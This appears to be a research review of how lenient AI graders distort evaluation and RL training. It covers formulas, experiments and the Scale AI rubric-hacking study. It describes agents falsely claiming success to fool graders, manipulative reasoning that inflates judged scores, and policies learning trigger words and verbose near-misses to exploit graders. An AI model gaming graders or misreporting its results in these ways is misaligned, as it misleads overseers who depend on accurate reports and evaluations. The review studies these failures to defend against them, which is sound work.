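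Because graders rely on the agent's text, they can pass a failed run when the agent confidently claims success. Suppose an agent has to rename a report and email it to a colleague. It mistypes the new name at step 12, sends the file at step 30, and finishes by writing that it has renamed and sent the report. A grader that receives the last five screenshots sees a sent email. The wrong name is either in an earlier screenshot that the grader never gets or in small type in one that it does. The agent's text mentions no problem, and nothing obvious on the screen contradicts it, so the grader passes the run. Consistent with this explanation, Sun and colleagues' graders were worst at catching hard failures in which the agent had misread the screen. They were better at catching planning errors, which leave traces in the text.

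The experiment doesn't prove that the text makes graders lenient, because Sun and colleagues report how many verdicts changed but not in which direction. Graders were also less accurate without the text, so it helps them more than it harms them. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) offers more direct evidence. When an agent reasoned confidently and manipulatively, two graders put its success rate about 20 points above the true rate, which was nearly the same as an ordinary agent's.

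### Apologies, citations and longer wording

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested whether small additions make a harmful answer look safer. Eleven graders from 2023 and 2024 compared original answers with altered copies, and the right verdict was always a tie. In one example, a chatbot had complied with a request for ten tweets claiming that "chemtrails" are real. The altered copy gave the same tweets after an apology and a statement that the chatbot couldn't respond.

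Nine of the graders clearly favoured the apologetic copy. GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time, with a net win rate (wins minus losses) of 97%. Command R Plus nearly always called a tie. The smaller Command R preferred the copy without the apology, giving the apologetic copy a net win rate of −49%.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then took pairs of answers from different models, as in a real evaluation, and altered all the answers from one model. Adding an apology raised that model's win rate by 10 to 15 points with five of the graders and lowered it by 8 points with Command R. Adding a made-up source lowered the win rate by up to 8 points or left it nearly unchanged. Lengthening the answers without changing their meaning shifted the win rate by no more than about 2 points. Swapping the order of the two answers shifted it by up to 29 points, but some graders favoured the first answer and others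 the second.

An apology pushes most graders' verdicts towards "safer", while the order of the answers only makes verdicts unreliable. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that chatbots usually apologise when they refuse an unsafe request, so apologies and safe answers tend to occur together. Because the graders were comparing answers, these experiments don't measure leniency itself.

### Scales, rubrics and reference answers

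Most changes to the layout of a grading prompt make scores unstable without making graders more lenient overall. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) reversed or shuffled the levels of five-point rubrics, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. These changes altered GPT-4o's scores for 16% to 28% of responses, depending on the change and the dataset, and Qwen3-32B's scores for up to 52%. The overall distribution of scores stayed much the same, except with the small Qwen3-8B.

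The order in which a rubric lists its score levels can consistently bias a single grader. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) rotated the levels so that each appeared equally often in each position. A grader with no position preference would choose each position 20% of the time. When rating news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the level listed last 31% of the time and the level listed first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 28% of the time and the last 17%. Rubrics usually list the lowest level first, so these preferences would raise Gemma's scores and lower GPT-OSS-20B's, though they partly cancel in an average over many graders.

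The order of the criteria also affects scores. When a prompt listed several criteria, moving one to a different position changed its average score by as much as 0.8 points out of 5.

The choice of scale slightly affects how well AI graders agree with people. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six AI graders scored 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The intraclass correlation between the students' average scores and the graders' was 0.85 on the 0–5 scale, 0.81 on 0–10 and 0.84 on 0–100. The best scale varied by task, and the 0–10 scale produced the lowest agreement overall but the highest for chatbots' answers to open-ended questions. The study reports how far the graders' scores were from the students' but not whether they were higher or lower, so it doesn't show whether any of the scales makes graders lenient.

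A reference answer with a mark attached is one of two other parts of the prompt that do move scores in a particular direction. Li, Dou and colleagues found that when they included an answer labelled 1, 2, 3 or 4, several graders gave other responses similar marks. An example worth 4 could therefore raise the marks of weak work. A reference answer with full marks didn't have this effect, and it gave the best agreement with human ratings. The full-mark result may not hold for proofs, where most of Ospanov and colleagues' graders became more lenient when given a correct solution and a marking scheme.

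The wording of the grading instructions also affects how lenient a grader is. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) compared three grading prompts for solutions to research-level mathematics problems. Scores were higher under some prompts than others, but all three ranked the solutions in nearly the same order, with correlations above 0.9. A developer who rewrites a grading prompt between two versions of a model can't tell from the scores alone whether the model improved or the grader became more lenient.

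### Reasons before or after the score

A grader can write its reasons before or after its score. Language models produce text in order, so reasons written after the score can justify it but not influence it.

In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), GPT-4 scored 25 sets of dialogues. Its average score was 5.34 when it gave reasons first and 3.26 when it gave the score first. Other models also generally gave higher scores with reasons first. The gap shrank when the researchers removed a set of special rules from the prompt, so its size depended partly on the other instructions. The researchers didn't compare the scores with experts' scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether the higher scores were too high or the lower ones too low.

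*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) compared an AI grader's ratings of 54 collections of computer code with reference scores. The grader rated quality from 1 to 5 and tended to be too generous. Four rounds of changes to its instructions, some aimed directly at leniency, brought no lasting improvement in exact agreement with the reference scores. Having the grader give its reasons before its score, without changing the rubric, raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9% and cut the average error from 0.72 to 0.57 points.

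The gain in agreement is five more collections out of 54, and only three more than with the original prompt. Engineers scored only 15 of the collections, and an AI model calibrated to their scores scored the rest, so the gain may partly reflect closer agreement with that model. Wahi doesn't report whether the grader's scores fell.

Having a grader give reasons before its score does not seem to make it consistently more or less lenient. It raised GPT-4's scores for dialogues, but DeepSeek-V3.2 became far less lenient with flawed proofs when it reasoned first. These results would be expected if the score follows from the reasons, since a grader that starts by listing strengths will probably give a higher score than one that starts by looking for errors.

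### What the experiments say about causes

Researchers usually blame leniency on training that makes models agreeable, failure to find errors, reliance on surface quality, or a preference for familiar text. These causes can operate together, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Reliance on surface features has the best experimental support, because Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant changed only the surface of the answers. Made-up sources and longer wording usually didn't raise scores in their tests, so graders didn't reward everything that looks impressive. Features that normally accompany good work in a particular field may matter more than general polish. In Wahi's tests, one program never released the memory it used and so would crash under heavy load. The grader praised its conventional style and gave it 4 out of 5, while the human expert gave it 1.

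It is harder to tell whether a lenient grader missed an error or noticed it and didn't penalize it. An early test by Zheng and colleagues suggests that graders miss errors, because GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong answers to mathematics questions when it had its own solution to compare them with. But *QEDBENCH* found graders that described a serious flaw in a proof and passed the proof anyway, and telling such graders to look harder won't help. In a similar case from Wahi, a grader noticed that a program silently discarded every error message, which hides faults from the people who have to fix them. It called this "defensive" and gave the program 4 out of 5.

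Brown and colleagues come closest to separating the two. They took the correct verdicts that a false note had overturned and sorted them by what the grader did differently. In 75% of these cases for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the grader investigated much as before, reached the correct conclusion again, and then changed its verdict to match the note. Smaller graders more often stopped looking early or invented evidence. However, AI models, including Opus 4.7, did the sorting. The result also covers only verdicts that a false note had changed, so it doesn't show how often graders find an error and ignore it when nobody has given them a hint.

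Those reversals fit the idea that training makes models agreeable in the sense of deferring to whoever wrote the prompt. If graders were also agreeable towards the work they judge, false claims of success should persuade them more than false claims of failure, but Brown and colleagues mostly found the opposite. None of these experiments varied the grader's training, so they can't show that training on human approval causes either kind of agreeableness. Testing that would require grading the same outputs with a model before and after such training.

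The evidence that graders prefer familiar text is the weakest. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes self-preference to graders favouring predictable text, since a model finds its own text easy to predict. If the preference extends to AI writing in general, it might also help explain why graders often overrate AI models' answers and underrate students' essays, although those comparisons differ in many other ways.

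Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran a small, unplanned test of whether graders favour their own writing, because they used Command R both to write the longer versions of the answers and to grade them. Command R favoured the longer versions over the originals by a net 8%, but so did Llama 3 70B, and Command R's preference disappeared when the answers came from different models. A better test would have several models reword the same answers without changing their meaning, then check whether each grader scores its own rewording highest.

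## Theory of how grader errors change what a model learns

The experiments above tested graders on fixed sets of outputs, but in training the outputs change because the policy learns to produce whatever scores well. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of graders for robots, individual errors tend to average out when a grader ranks work that a model produced without access to the scores. A policy in training has access to the scores, so the harm depends on whether it can find bad answers that the grader accepts.

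### Training with a grader's scores

Most of the published theory concerns group-relative training, and in particular an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). One step of it works like this:

1. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, say eight.
2. The grader scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and usually divides by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
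4. The algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If the grader accepts three of the eight answers, the mean score is 0.375. Before the division, each accepted answer has an advantage of +0.625 and each rejected one −0.375.

Only score differences within the group affect the advantages. If a grader adds one point to every score, the mean also rises by one point and the advantages stay the same. A signed bias that would ruin an evaluation can therefore be harmless in training.

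The bonus becomes harmful when scores reach the top of the scale. If all eight answers get full marks, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The lenient grader from the first section (TPR 0.96, TNR 0.25) accepts 85.5% of answers when half are good, so it accepts all eight in a group about 29% of the time (0.855 to the eighth power). A perfect grader would give all eight the same verdict less than 1% of the time. Groups without any signal are still common, because prompts are often very easy or very hard for the policy. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) cites an experiment in which 69% of groups of four gave no signal.

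### Uniform leniency

Leniency is uniform if the grader accepts every bad answer with the same probability. The expected score is then TPR for a good answer and 1 − TNR for a bad one. The difference, TPR − (1 − TNR), is Youden's J, which is 0.21 for the lenient grader and 1 for a perfect one. If a share *g* of the answers is good, the expected group mean is the reported pass rate, (1 − TNR) + J*g*. Subtracting this mean from the expected scores leaves J(1 − *g*) for a good answer and −J*g* for a bad one. As long as J is positive, good answers score above the mean on average and bad ones below it, so the model learns more slowly but in the same direction.

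Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into a theory of whole training runs. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores, σ, makes the gap J/σ. In their simplest model, the share *b* of bad answers then changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × *b*²(1 − *b*)²,

where η is the learning rate. Bad answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. At J = 0 the policy only drifts. Random errors with a positive J would therefore affect the rate of learning but not its "fate".

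Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps needed, and by the same rule a J of 0.21 would require nearly five times as many. But σ also depends on the grader and on *g*. By the full formula, a model trained with the lenient grader learns at 30% of the speed it would with a perfect grader when half the answers are good, and at only 15% when a tenth are. A strict grader with the two rates swapped (TPR 0.25, TNR 0.96) has the same J, but the model would learn at 26% of full speed when a tenth of the answers are good. At the same J, leniency slows learning more than strictness does on prompts that the policy usually gets wrong, and less on prompts that it usually gets right.

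To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped some of an automatic checker's verdicts. The false negative rate in the table is the share of good answers rejected.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
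| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |

The model solved 12.8% before training, so the sign of J correctly predicted the direction of learning. The runs don't show that noise leaves the final result unchanged, because they stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind.

The lenient checker did worse than the strict one at the same J, as the formula predicts for a model that fails most problems. Rad and colleagues instead explain the difference by their result on the last stage of training, but that result implies that the lenient checker should have done better.

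The theory assumes small training steps, answers that are either right or wrong, and errors that don't depend on an answer's content. It also assumes that the policy sometimes gets the answer right, since training can't reinforce an answer that never appears. Many developers penalize the policy for moving away from the starting model. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty, the policy's final accuracy depends on J, so even random errors lower it.

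#### Errors that strike a whole group

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reversed all the verdicts in a group together with probability *p*. A reversal changes the sign of every advantage, so the expected advantage is 1 − 2*p* times the true one. This factor is again J, because both error rates equal *p*. A Qwen model learning to program lost less than one percentage point at reversal rates up to 20%, although the interval at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points. It lost about two points at 30%.

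Reversing verdicts on individual answers was more harmful than reversing them for whole groups. At a 10% rate, individual reversals cut the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, while whole-group reversals cut it only to 89.1%. Two kinds of random error with the same J can therefore have different effects.

The paper's title is too broad a claim about AI graders. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the program tests with an AI grader, the best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one. They ran each grader once and state that their results don't establish robustness to persistent biases.

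#### Correcting for known error rates

Cai, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat the grader as a noisy channel with separate false positive and false negative rates. If a developer knows both rates, replacing each score *r* with

(*r* − false positive rate) / J

restores an expected score of 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones. With the lenient grader's rates, an accepted answer gets +1.19 and a rejected one −3.57. The averages are right, but a few rejections can swing the training. Cai and colleagues also give a second correction, which needs only the false negative rate and Cai and colleagues found it more stable under heavy noise. *Noise-corrected GRPO* likewise estimates the rates at which errors flip the reward and then removes their bias.

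Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, that such corrections must be applied after group normalisation, which would otherwise cancel them. The corrections also assume that the grader has the same error rate on all bad answers.

### Exploitable leniency

A policy can exploit a grader's leniency if the false acceptances depend on a feature the policy can produce. Suppose a grader accepts 96% of correct answers, 10% of plainly wrong answers, and 97% of polished wrong answers. These rates and the starting shares in the table are invented.

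| Kind of answer | Share at the start | Accepted | Average score minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 96% | +0.515 |
| Plainly wrong | 60% | 10% | −0.345 |
| Polished but wrong | 10% | 97% | +0.525 |

The mean score is 0.445, so a polished wrong answer earns slightly more reinforcement than a correct one.

This grader does well when tested on the starting policy's answers. It accepts only 22% of the bad ones, and its J is 0.74, compared with 0.21 for the uniformly lenient grader. But training removes the plainly wrong answers. If they all disappear and the other two kinds grow in proportion, the policy will be right 75% of the time, while the grader will accept 96% of its answers. Every remaining bad answer will be polished, so the false positive rate will rise to 97% and J will fall to −0.01. Learning will then stall because the grader will accept all eight answers in about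 three quarters of groups.

Correcting with the average error rates wouldn't help, because at the start the formula above would give polished wrong answers an expected score of 1.01 and correct answers 1.00.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) planted exploitable errors in an exact checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. One version accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The policy learned to put the word in front of mostly sound working, and its accuracy levelled off below what training with the exact checker achieved. Another version accepted any answer containing "python". The policy learned to write code-like text followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64.3% and 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for training without errors.

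Egashira and colleagues then tried many three-token phrases as triggers. They could largely predict the outcome from how often the phrase appeared before training and whether answers containing it had above- or below-average true scores. Common phrases caused collapse if those answers were below average and a plateau if they were above. Rare phrases whose answers were below average died out.

The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how training turned out. When the checker accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, accuracy levelled off. Accepting them on one side only caused fewer false acceptances at the start but led to worse results. Systematic false rejections did less damage. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

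One response is to trust a lenient grader's rejections more than its acceptances. With the uniformly lenient grader and a policy that is right half the time, 86% of rejections are correct, but only 56% of acceptances are. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which an AI grader flagged only 9% to 13% of failed olympiad solutions but was nearly always right when it did. Learning only from rejections avoids directly rewarding errors that the grader accepts. However, making rejected answers less likely makes other answers more likely, and these may include polished errors.

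### What audits add

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when errors make up a growing share of the answers a grader accepts. They assume a fixed grader that never rejects a correct answer, and a policy that follows the exact gradient of its acceptance rate. Correct answers and accepted errors count equally toward that rate, so whether the share of errors grows depends on which of the two the policy can increase more easily.

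Two forces determine this. The first favours accepted errors in proportion to the share they already have. The second favours them if the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones make accepted errors likelier still, but it can also work against them. In the simplest case, with one answer of each kind, the logarithm of the ratio of accepted errors to correct answers changes at the rate

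(1 − *h* − *c*)(*h* − *c*),

where *h* is the probability of the accepted error and *c* that of the correct answer. Whichever is more common pulls ahead. In the invented example, correct answers start three times as common as polished errors, so they would probably win. On a harder task, where polished errors outnumbered correct answers, the errors would.

Moya and colleagues also prove that a monitor relying only on the training record can't reliably detect accepted errors or identify which answers are wrong. Nor can it guarantee to reduce these errors without losing correct answers. Two training runs could have the same grader, random choices, prompts, answers, verdicts and updates, even though every accepted answer is correct in one run and some are wrong in the other. Because the records are identical, the monitor must reach the same conclusion about both. Collecting more verdicts from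 the same grader doesn't help. The theorem doesn't rule out good guesses, and a monitor with some knowledge of the task may still recognise a mistake.

An audit supplies the missing information by revealing whether an accepted answer is correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to lower the probability of known errors, and they remove any part of this correction that would change how fast total acceptance grows, so the probability the errors lose goes to correct answers. They prove that accepted errors become rarer and correct answers more common as long as the correction outweighs the pressure from the grader's rewards. The proof requires audits to cover all of the policy's accepted errors, although partial coverage can also work.

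They tried this on a small language model that had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a wrong answer that would pass. After ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. After training with audits of a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were correct. Audits are easy here because a program can label every answer without error. Experts auditing medical advice would disagree and make mistakes.

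Egashira and colleagues' results suggest that the number of exact checks needed depends on the error. When the exact checker was used at every tenth step, learning was only delayed instead of plateauing, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step.

### Where the results disagree

Gupta and Joshi conclude that most of the apparent contradictions come from comparing different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues, whose main experiments used random reversals, found noise tolerable. Zhu and Kang called noisy data "destructive" in a 2026 paper, but they used wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes, so the errors consistently rewarded what the model already got wrong.

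Findings on whether extra computing can make up for a noisy grader are harder to reconcile. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics and gave them more attempts per prompt. The accuracy gap caused by noise persisted, and false negatives did more harm than false positives, the reverse of what Rad and colleagues found.

The first finding counts against the practical advice to buy more computing, but it is a weak test of the theory, because the theory is about more training steps, not more attempts per step. The second finding may not be a contradiction. By Rad and colleagues' formula, false negatives do more harm than false positives once a policy gets more than half of its answers right, and these models may have passed that point.

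Other results fit the role of J less easily. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards, with a J of 0, raised a Qwen mathematics model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers still dispute whether the cause is the training algorithm, test problems the model had already seen, or the model's existing ability. In another experiment, a Llama model collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was 0.4. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so nobody knows how far the usual results extend to other models.

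The review also cites Plesner and colleagues as advising readers to prefer graders that make few false acceptances, which conflicts with Rad and colleagues' advice to maximise J. But Plesner and colleagues say in the current version of their paper that it does not establish a general preference for such graders.

The largest gap is in the theory of exploitable errors. Gupta and Joshi note that no one has done an equivalent of Rad and colleagues' analysis for these errors under group-relative training. Moya and colleagues come close, but their policy follows the raw acceptance rate rather than advantages within a group.

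### Predictions about compounding

Leniency compounds if training makes accepted errors more common. If the leniency is uniform, training should make them less common. Accepted errors make up (1 − TNR)(1 − *g*) of all outputs, where *g* is the share of outputs that are good, so with a TNR of 0.25 they fall from 37.5% when half of outputs are good to 7.5% when 90% are. Accepted errors can become more common when the leniency is exploitable, as in the invented example, where they rise from 15.7% of outputs to about 24%.

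The theory therefore predicts that accepted errors will compound when the policy already produces the triggering feature fairly often and can increase it at least as easily as it can increase correct answers. If correct answers are common and easy to reinforce, accepted errors may become less frequent even if the grader never improves.

To test whether accepted errors compound, experts would have to label random samples of the policy's outputs throughout training and count accepted errors as a share of all outputs. If that share stayed level or fell over a long run, even though the policy could easily produce the triggering feature, the prediction of compounding would be wrong for that grader. A rising false positive rate would not be enough to confirm the prediction. In the example, it would climb from 22% to 97% as the plainly wrong answers disappeared, even if polished errors never became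 more common. The theory of uniform errors would be less plausible if true accuracy kept falling while J, measured on the policy's current outputs, stayed positive.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, reports a case in which grader errors did not compound. Zhang trained three small models on Python problems whose standard tests accept some wrong programs, and accept the same ones every time. In the main model, the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, and about half of the false acceptances Zhang checked were real bugs. The share of false acceptances stayed flat during training in two models and fell in the third. Training the main model with much more thorough tests improved its accuracy on new problems by only 0.20 points.

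These runs lasted 400 steps and used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so they don't rule out growth in longer runs or larger models. The kind of error may matter as well. A bug that the tests for one problem miss is usually no use on the next problem, whereas a polished style could raise an AI grader's score on every prompt.

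## Training runs with weak and strong graders

To find out whether a grader's leniency compounds, researchers have to train a policy on the grader's scores and keep checking the policy's outputs with a more accurate measure. The comparisons below used a stronger AI model, a larger set of tests or a known right answer. None used a panel of experts to follow a policy through training.

The most detailed comparison comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI models. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy on medical questions, once with a weak grader and once with a strong one, then did the same with science questions.

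### One policy and two graders

The runs used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on either 12,519 medical questions or 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own rubric. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024, and the strong grader was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that costs much more to run.

The grader marks each criterion 1 or 0, and the reward is

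R = [Σ⁺ *w* × *g* + Σ⁻ |*w*| × (1 − *g*)] / Σ |*w*|,

where *g* is the mark, *w* is the criterion's weight, Σ⁺ adds up the criteria with positive weights (things a response should do) and Σ⁻ those with negative weights (things it should avoid). The result lies between 0 and 1. All the weights in these rubrics were positive, so the reward was simply the weighted share of criteria that the grader credited.

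Every 25 training steps, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the policy's responses to 300 test questions in each domain. The panel used the same rubrics and instructions as the grader. The panel's reward counted a criterion as met only if all three models accepted it.

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked how much of what the policy had just learned to get credit for was real. Their exploitation rate is

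(weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria).

A criterion is newly credited if the training grader accepts it at one checkpoint but did not accept it at the previous one. If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 10 and the panel unanimously rejects some of them, with a combined weight of 4, the exploitation rate is 40%.

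| Grader | Domain | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The third column is a share of all criteria, including those the response met, so it is lower than the false positive rate. Judging by the panel's scores, the untrained policy probably met about 30% of the criteria. If so, GPT-4o-mini accepted about 15% of the unmet criteria in medicine and 28% in science, and its Youden's J was about 0.6 in both. That is far better than the lenient grader's 0.21 in the earlier examples, and a developer could easily have considered it good enough.

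The exploitation rate can rise even if the total number of false credits stays the same. The policy writes a new response at each checkpoint, so some criteria gain credit by luck. Once the policy stops improving, lucky and mistaken credits make up a larger share of new credits, which can raise the rate.

The rewards are better evidence. With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward was at or near its highest at the end of each run, but the panel's reward peaked earlier. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.246 to 0.379 and then fell to 0.360. In science, it rose from 0.302 to 0.357 and then fell to 0.353. The gap between the two rewards therefore kept widening after the policy had stopped improving. With GPT-OSS-120B, the two rewards stayed close throughout.

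Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies earned higher rewards from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The team trained only once in each configuration, so they can't show how much the results vary between runs, though the pattern appeared in all four runs with the weak grader.

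#### An outside test

The medical policies were also tested on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians. GPT-4.1, which was neither a training grader nor a panel member, graded the answers.

| Training step | Policy trained with GPT-4o-mini | Policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 50 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
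| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

For the first 50 steps, the choice of grader made no difference. The policy trained with the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. (Mahmoud and colleagues report a 25% loss, but their scores work out to 19%.) The policy still finished well above its starting point, with about 60% of the improvement that the strong grader produced.

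#### How good the panel is

Since the panel consists of AI models, its errors could distort these results. Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with medical and science experts on about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels in each domain. They measured agreement using macro-F1, which averages a grader's performance on passes and on fails and is 100 for perfect agreement. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5.

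By this test, the panel was hardly more accurate than the strong grader it was checking. Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates a lower bound because a criterion counts only if all three panel models reject it. That would be true if the panel's unanimous rejections were always right, but unanimous rejections scored only 80.5 and 80.3 against the experts. The panel probably rejected some deserved credits in the runs with GPT-OSS-120B. The rise with GPT-4o-mini is harder to attribute to the panel, because the policy also got worse on HealthBench.

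GPT-4o-mini was only four to six points behind GPT-OSS-120B on the experts' labels, which seems a small gap given how differently the training runs turned out. But the labelled responses came from older GPT-4 models and had different rubrics.

### Three kinds of grading error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 cases in which a training grader newly credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 then described why each error happened, without mentioning the subject matter, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups.

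- Partial satisfaction, 36.0%. The criterion has several parts, and the grader credits a response that meets only some of them. In nearly all of these cases, the response does one of two required things.
- Unstated content, 34.6%. The grader credits a claim that the response only implies, or a claim without the reason or qualification that the criterion requires.
- Loose matching, 29.4%. The grader credits a related idea, or any discussion of the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

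One criterion in the rubrics requires a response to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A grader would make the first error by crediting a response that left out the dilution, the second by crediting one that didn't state the claim but from which a doctor could work it out, and the third by crediting a general remark about blood changes in pregnancy.

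GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same for both graders and barely changed during training. The policy produced more of the near misses that the grader had credited from the start, and apparently didn't discover a special trick that fooled it.

All three errors reward responses that cover a lot of relevant material imprecisely, so a policy can exploit them on every question by writing more. In medicine, responses grew to 4.1 times their original length with GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 times with GPT-OSS-120B. Length may therefore be the kind of feature that, in theory, makes leniency exploitable, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this by limiting response length.

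### A signal for when to stop training

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They call it the self-internalization gap and compute it as follows:

1. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have the policy write ten responses to each of 300 questions.
2. They calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to each response, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without it.
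3. They subtract the value with the rubric from the value without it, and average the differences.

The result is zero or negative on average. It moves towards zero as the policy's writing without the rubric becomes more like its writing with the rubric. This is a useful target because even the untrained policy, when it could read the rubric, earned a panel reward of 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science, about twice what training achieved without the rubric.

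In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the gap peaked in the middle of training and then levelled off or reversed. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward. The training grader's score did not indicate this peak, which is also a problem for anyone who uses that score to choose a checkpoint for release.

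Early stopping helped only a little in these runs because the policies had not declined much by the end. Across the three policy sizes in medicine, stopping at the signal's peak would have given a checkpoint at most 0.13 points of panel reward (out of 100) below the best one. Relying on the training grader would have given one between 0.45 and 1.81 points below the best. Early stopping would help more in a longer run or one that collapsed.

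The signal also can't detect a fault in the rubric, because it measures how well the policy has learned that rubric. With GPT-OSS-120B, the signal kept improving to the end of training, even though the responses were getting worse in other ways.

### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare responses from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B and the untrained policy. The models preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's response on 78.4% when they didn't. The table gives the models' average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

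| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style, and only 8.6% to criteria that require errors or unwanted content to be absent. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. During training, the weighted share of "presence" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "absence" criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

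The responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more claims, including more false ones. Responses that met more of the "presence" criteria tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher percentage of false claims. The trained policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

The judges' instructions magnified this. Judges had to give 5 for factual correctness to a response with one or two minor errors, and 1 to a response with five or more false claims, however many true claims it contained. They also had to prefer a short, fully accurate response to a long list with several errors. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it favours the untrained policy, and different instructions might have produced a smaller reversal. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't ask doctors which responses were better.

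The same comparison on HealthBench questions showed a much smaller drop in overall quality, 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but the policy hadn't trained on those rubrics and these judges didn't see them. A simpler explanation is that the policy's answers grew only 1.7 times longer on these questions.

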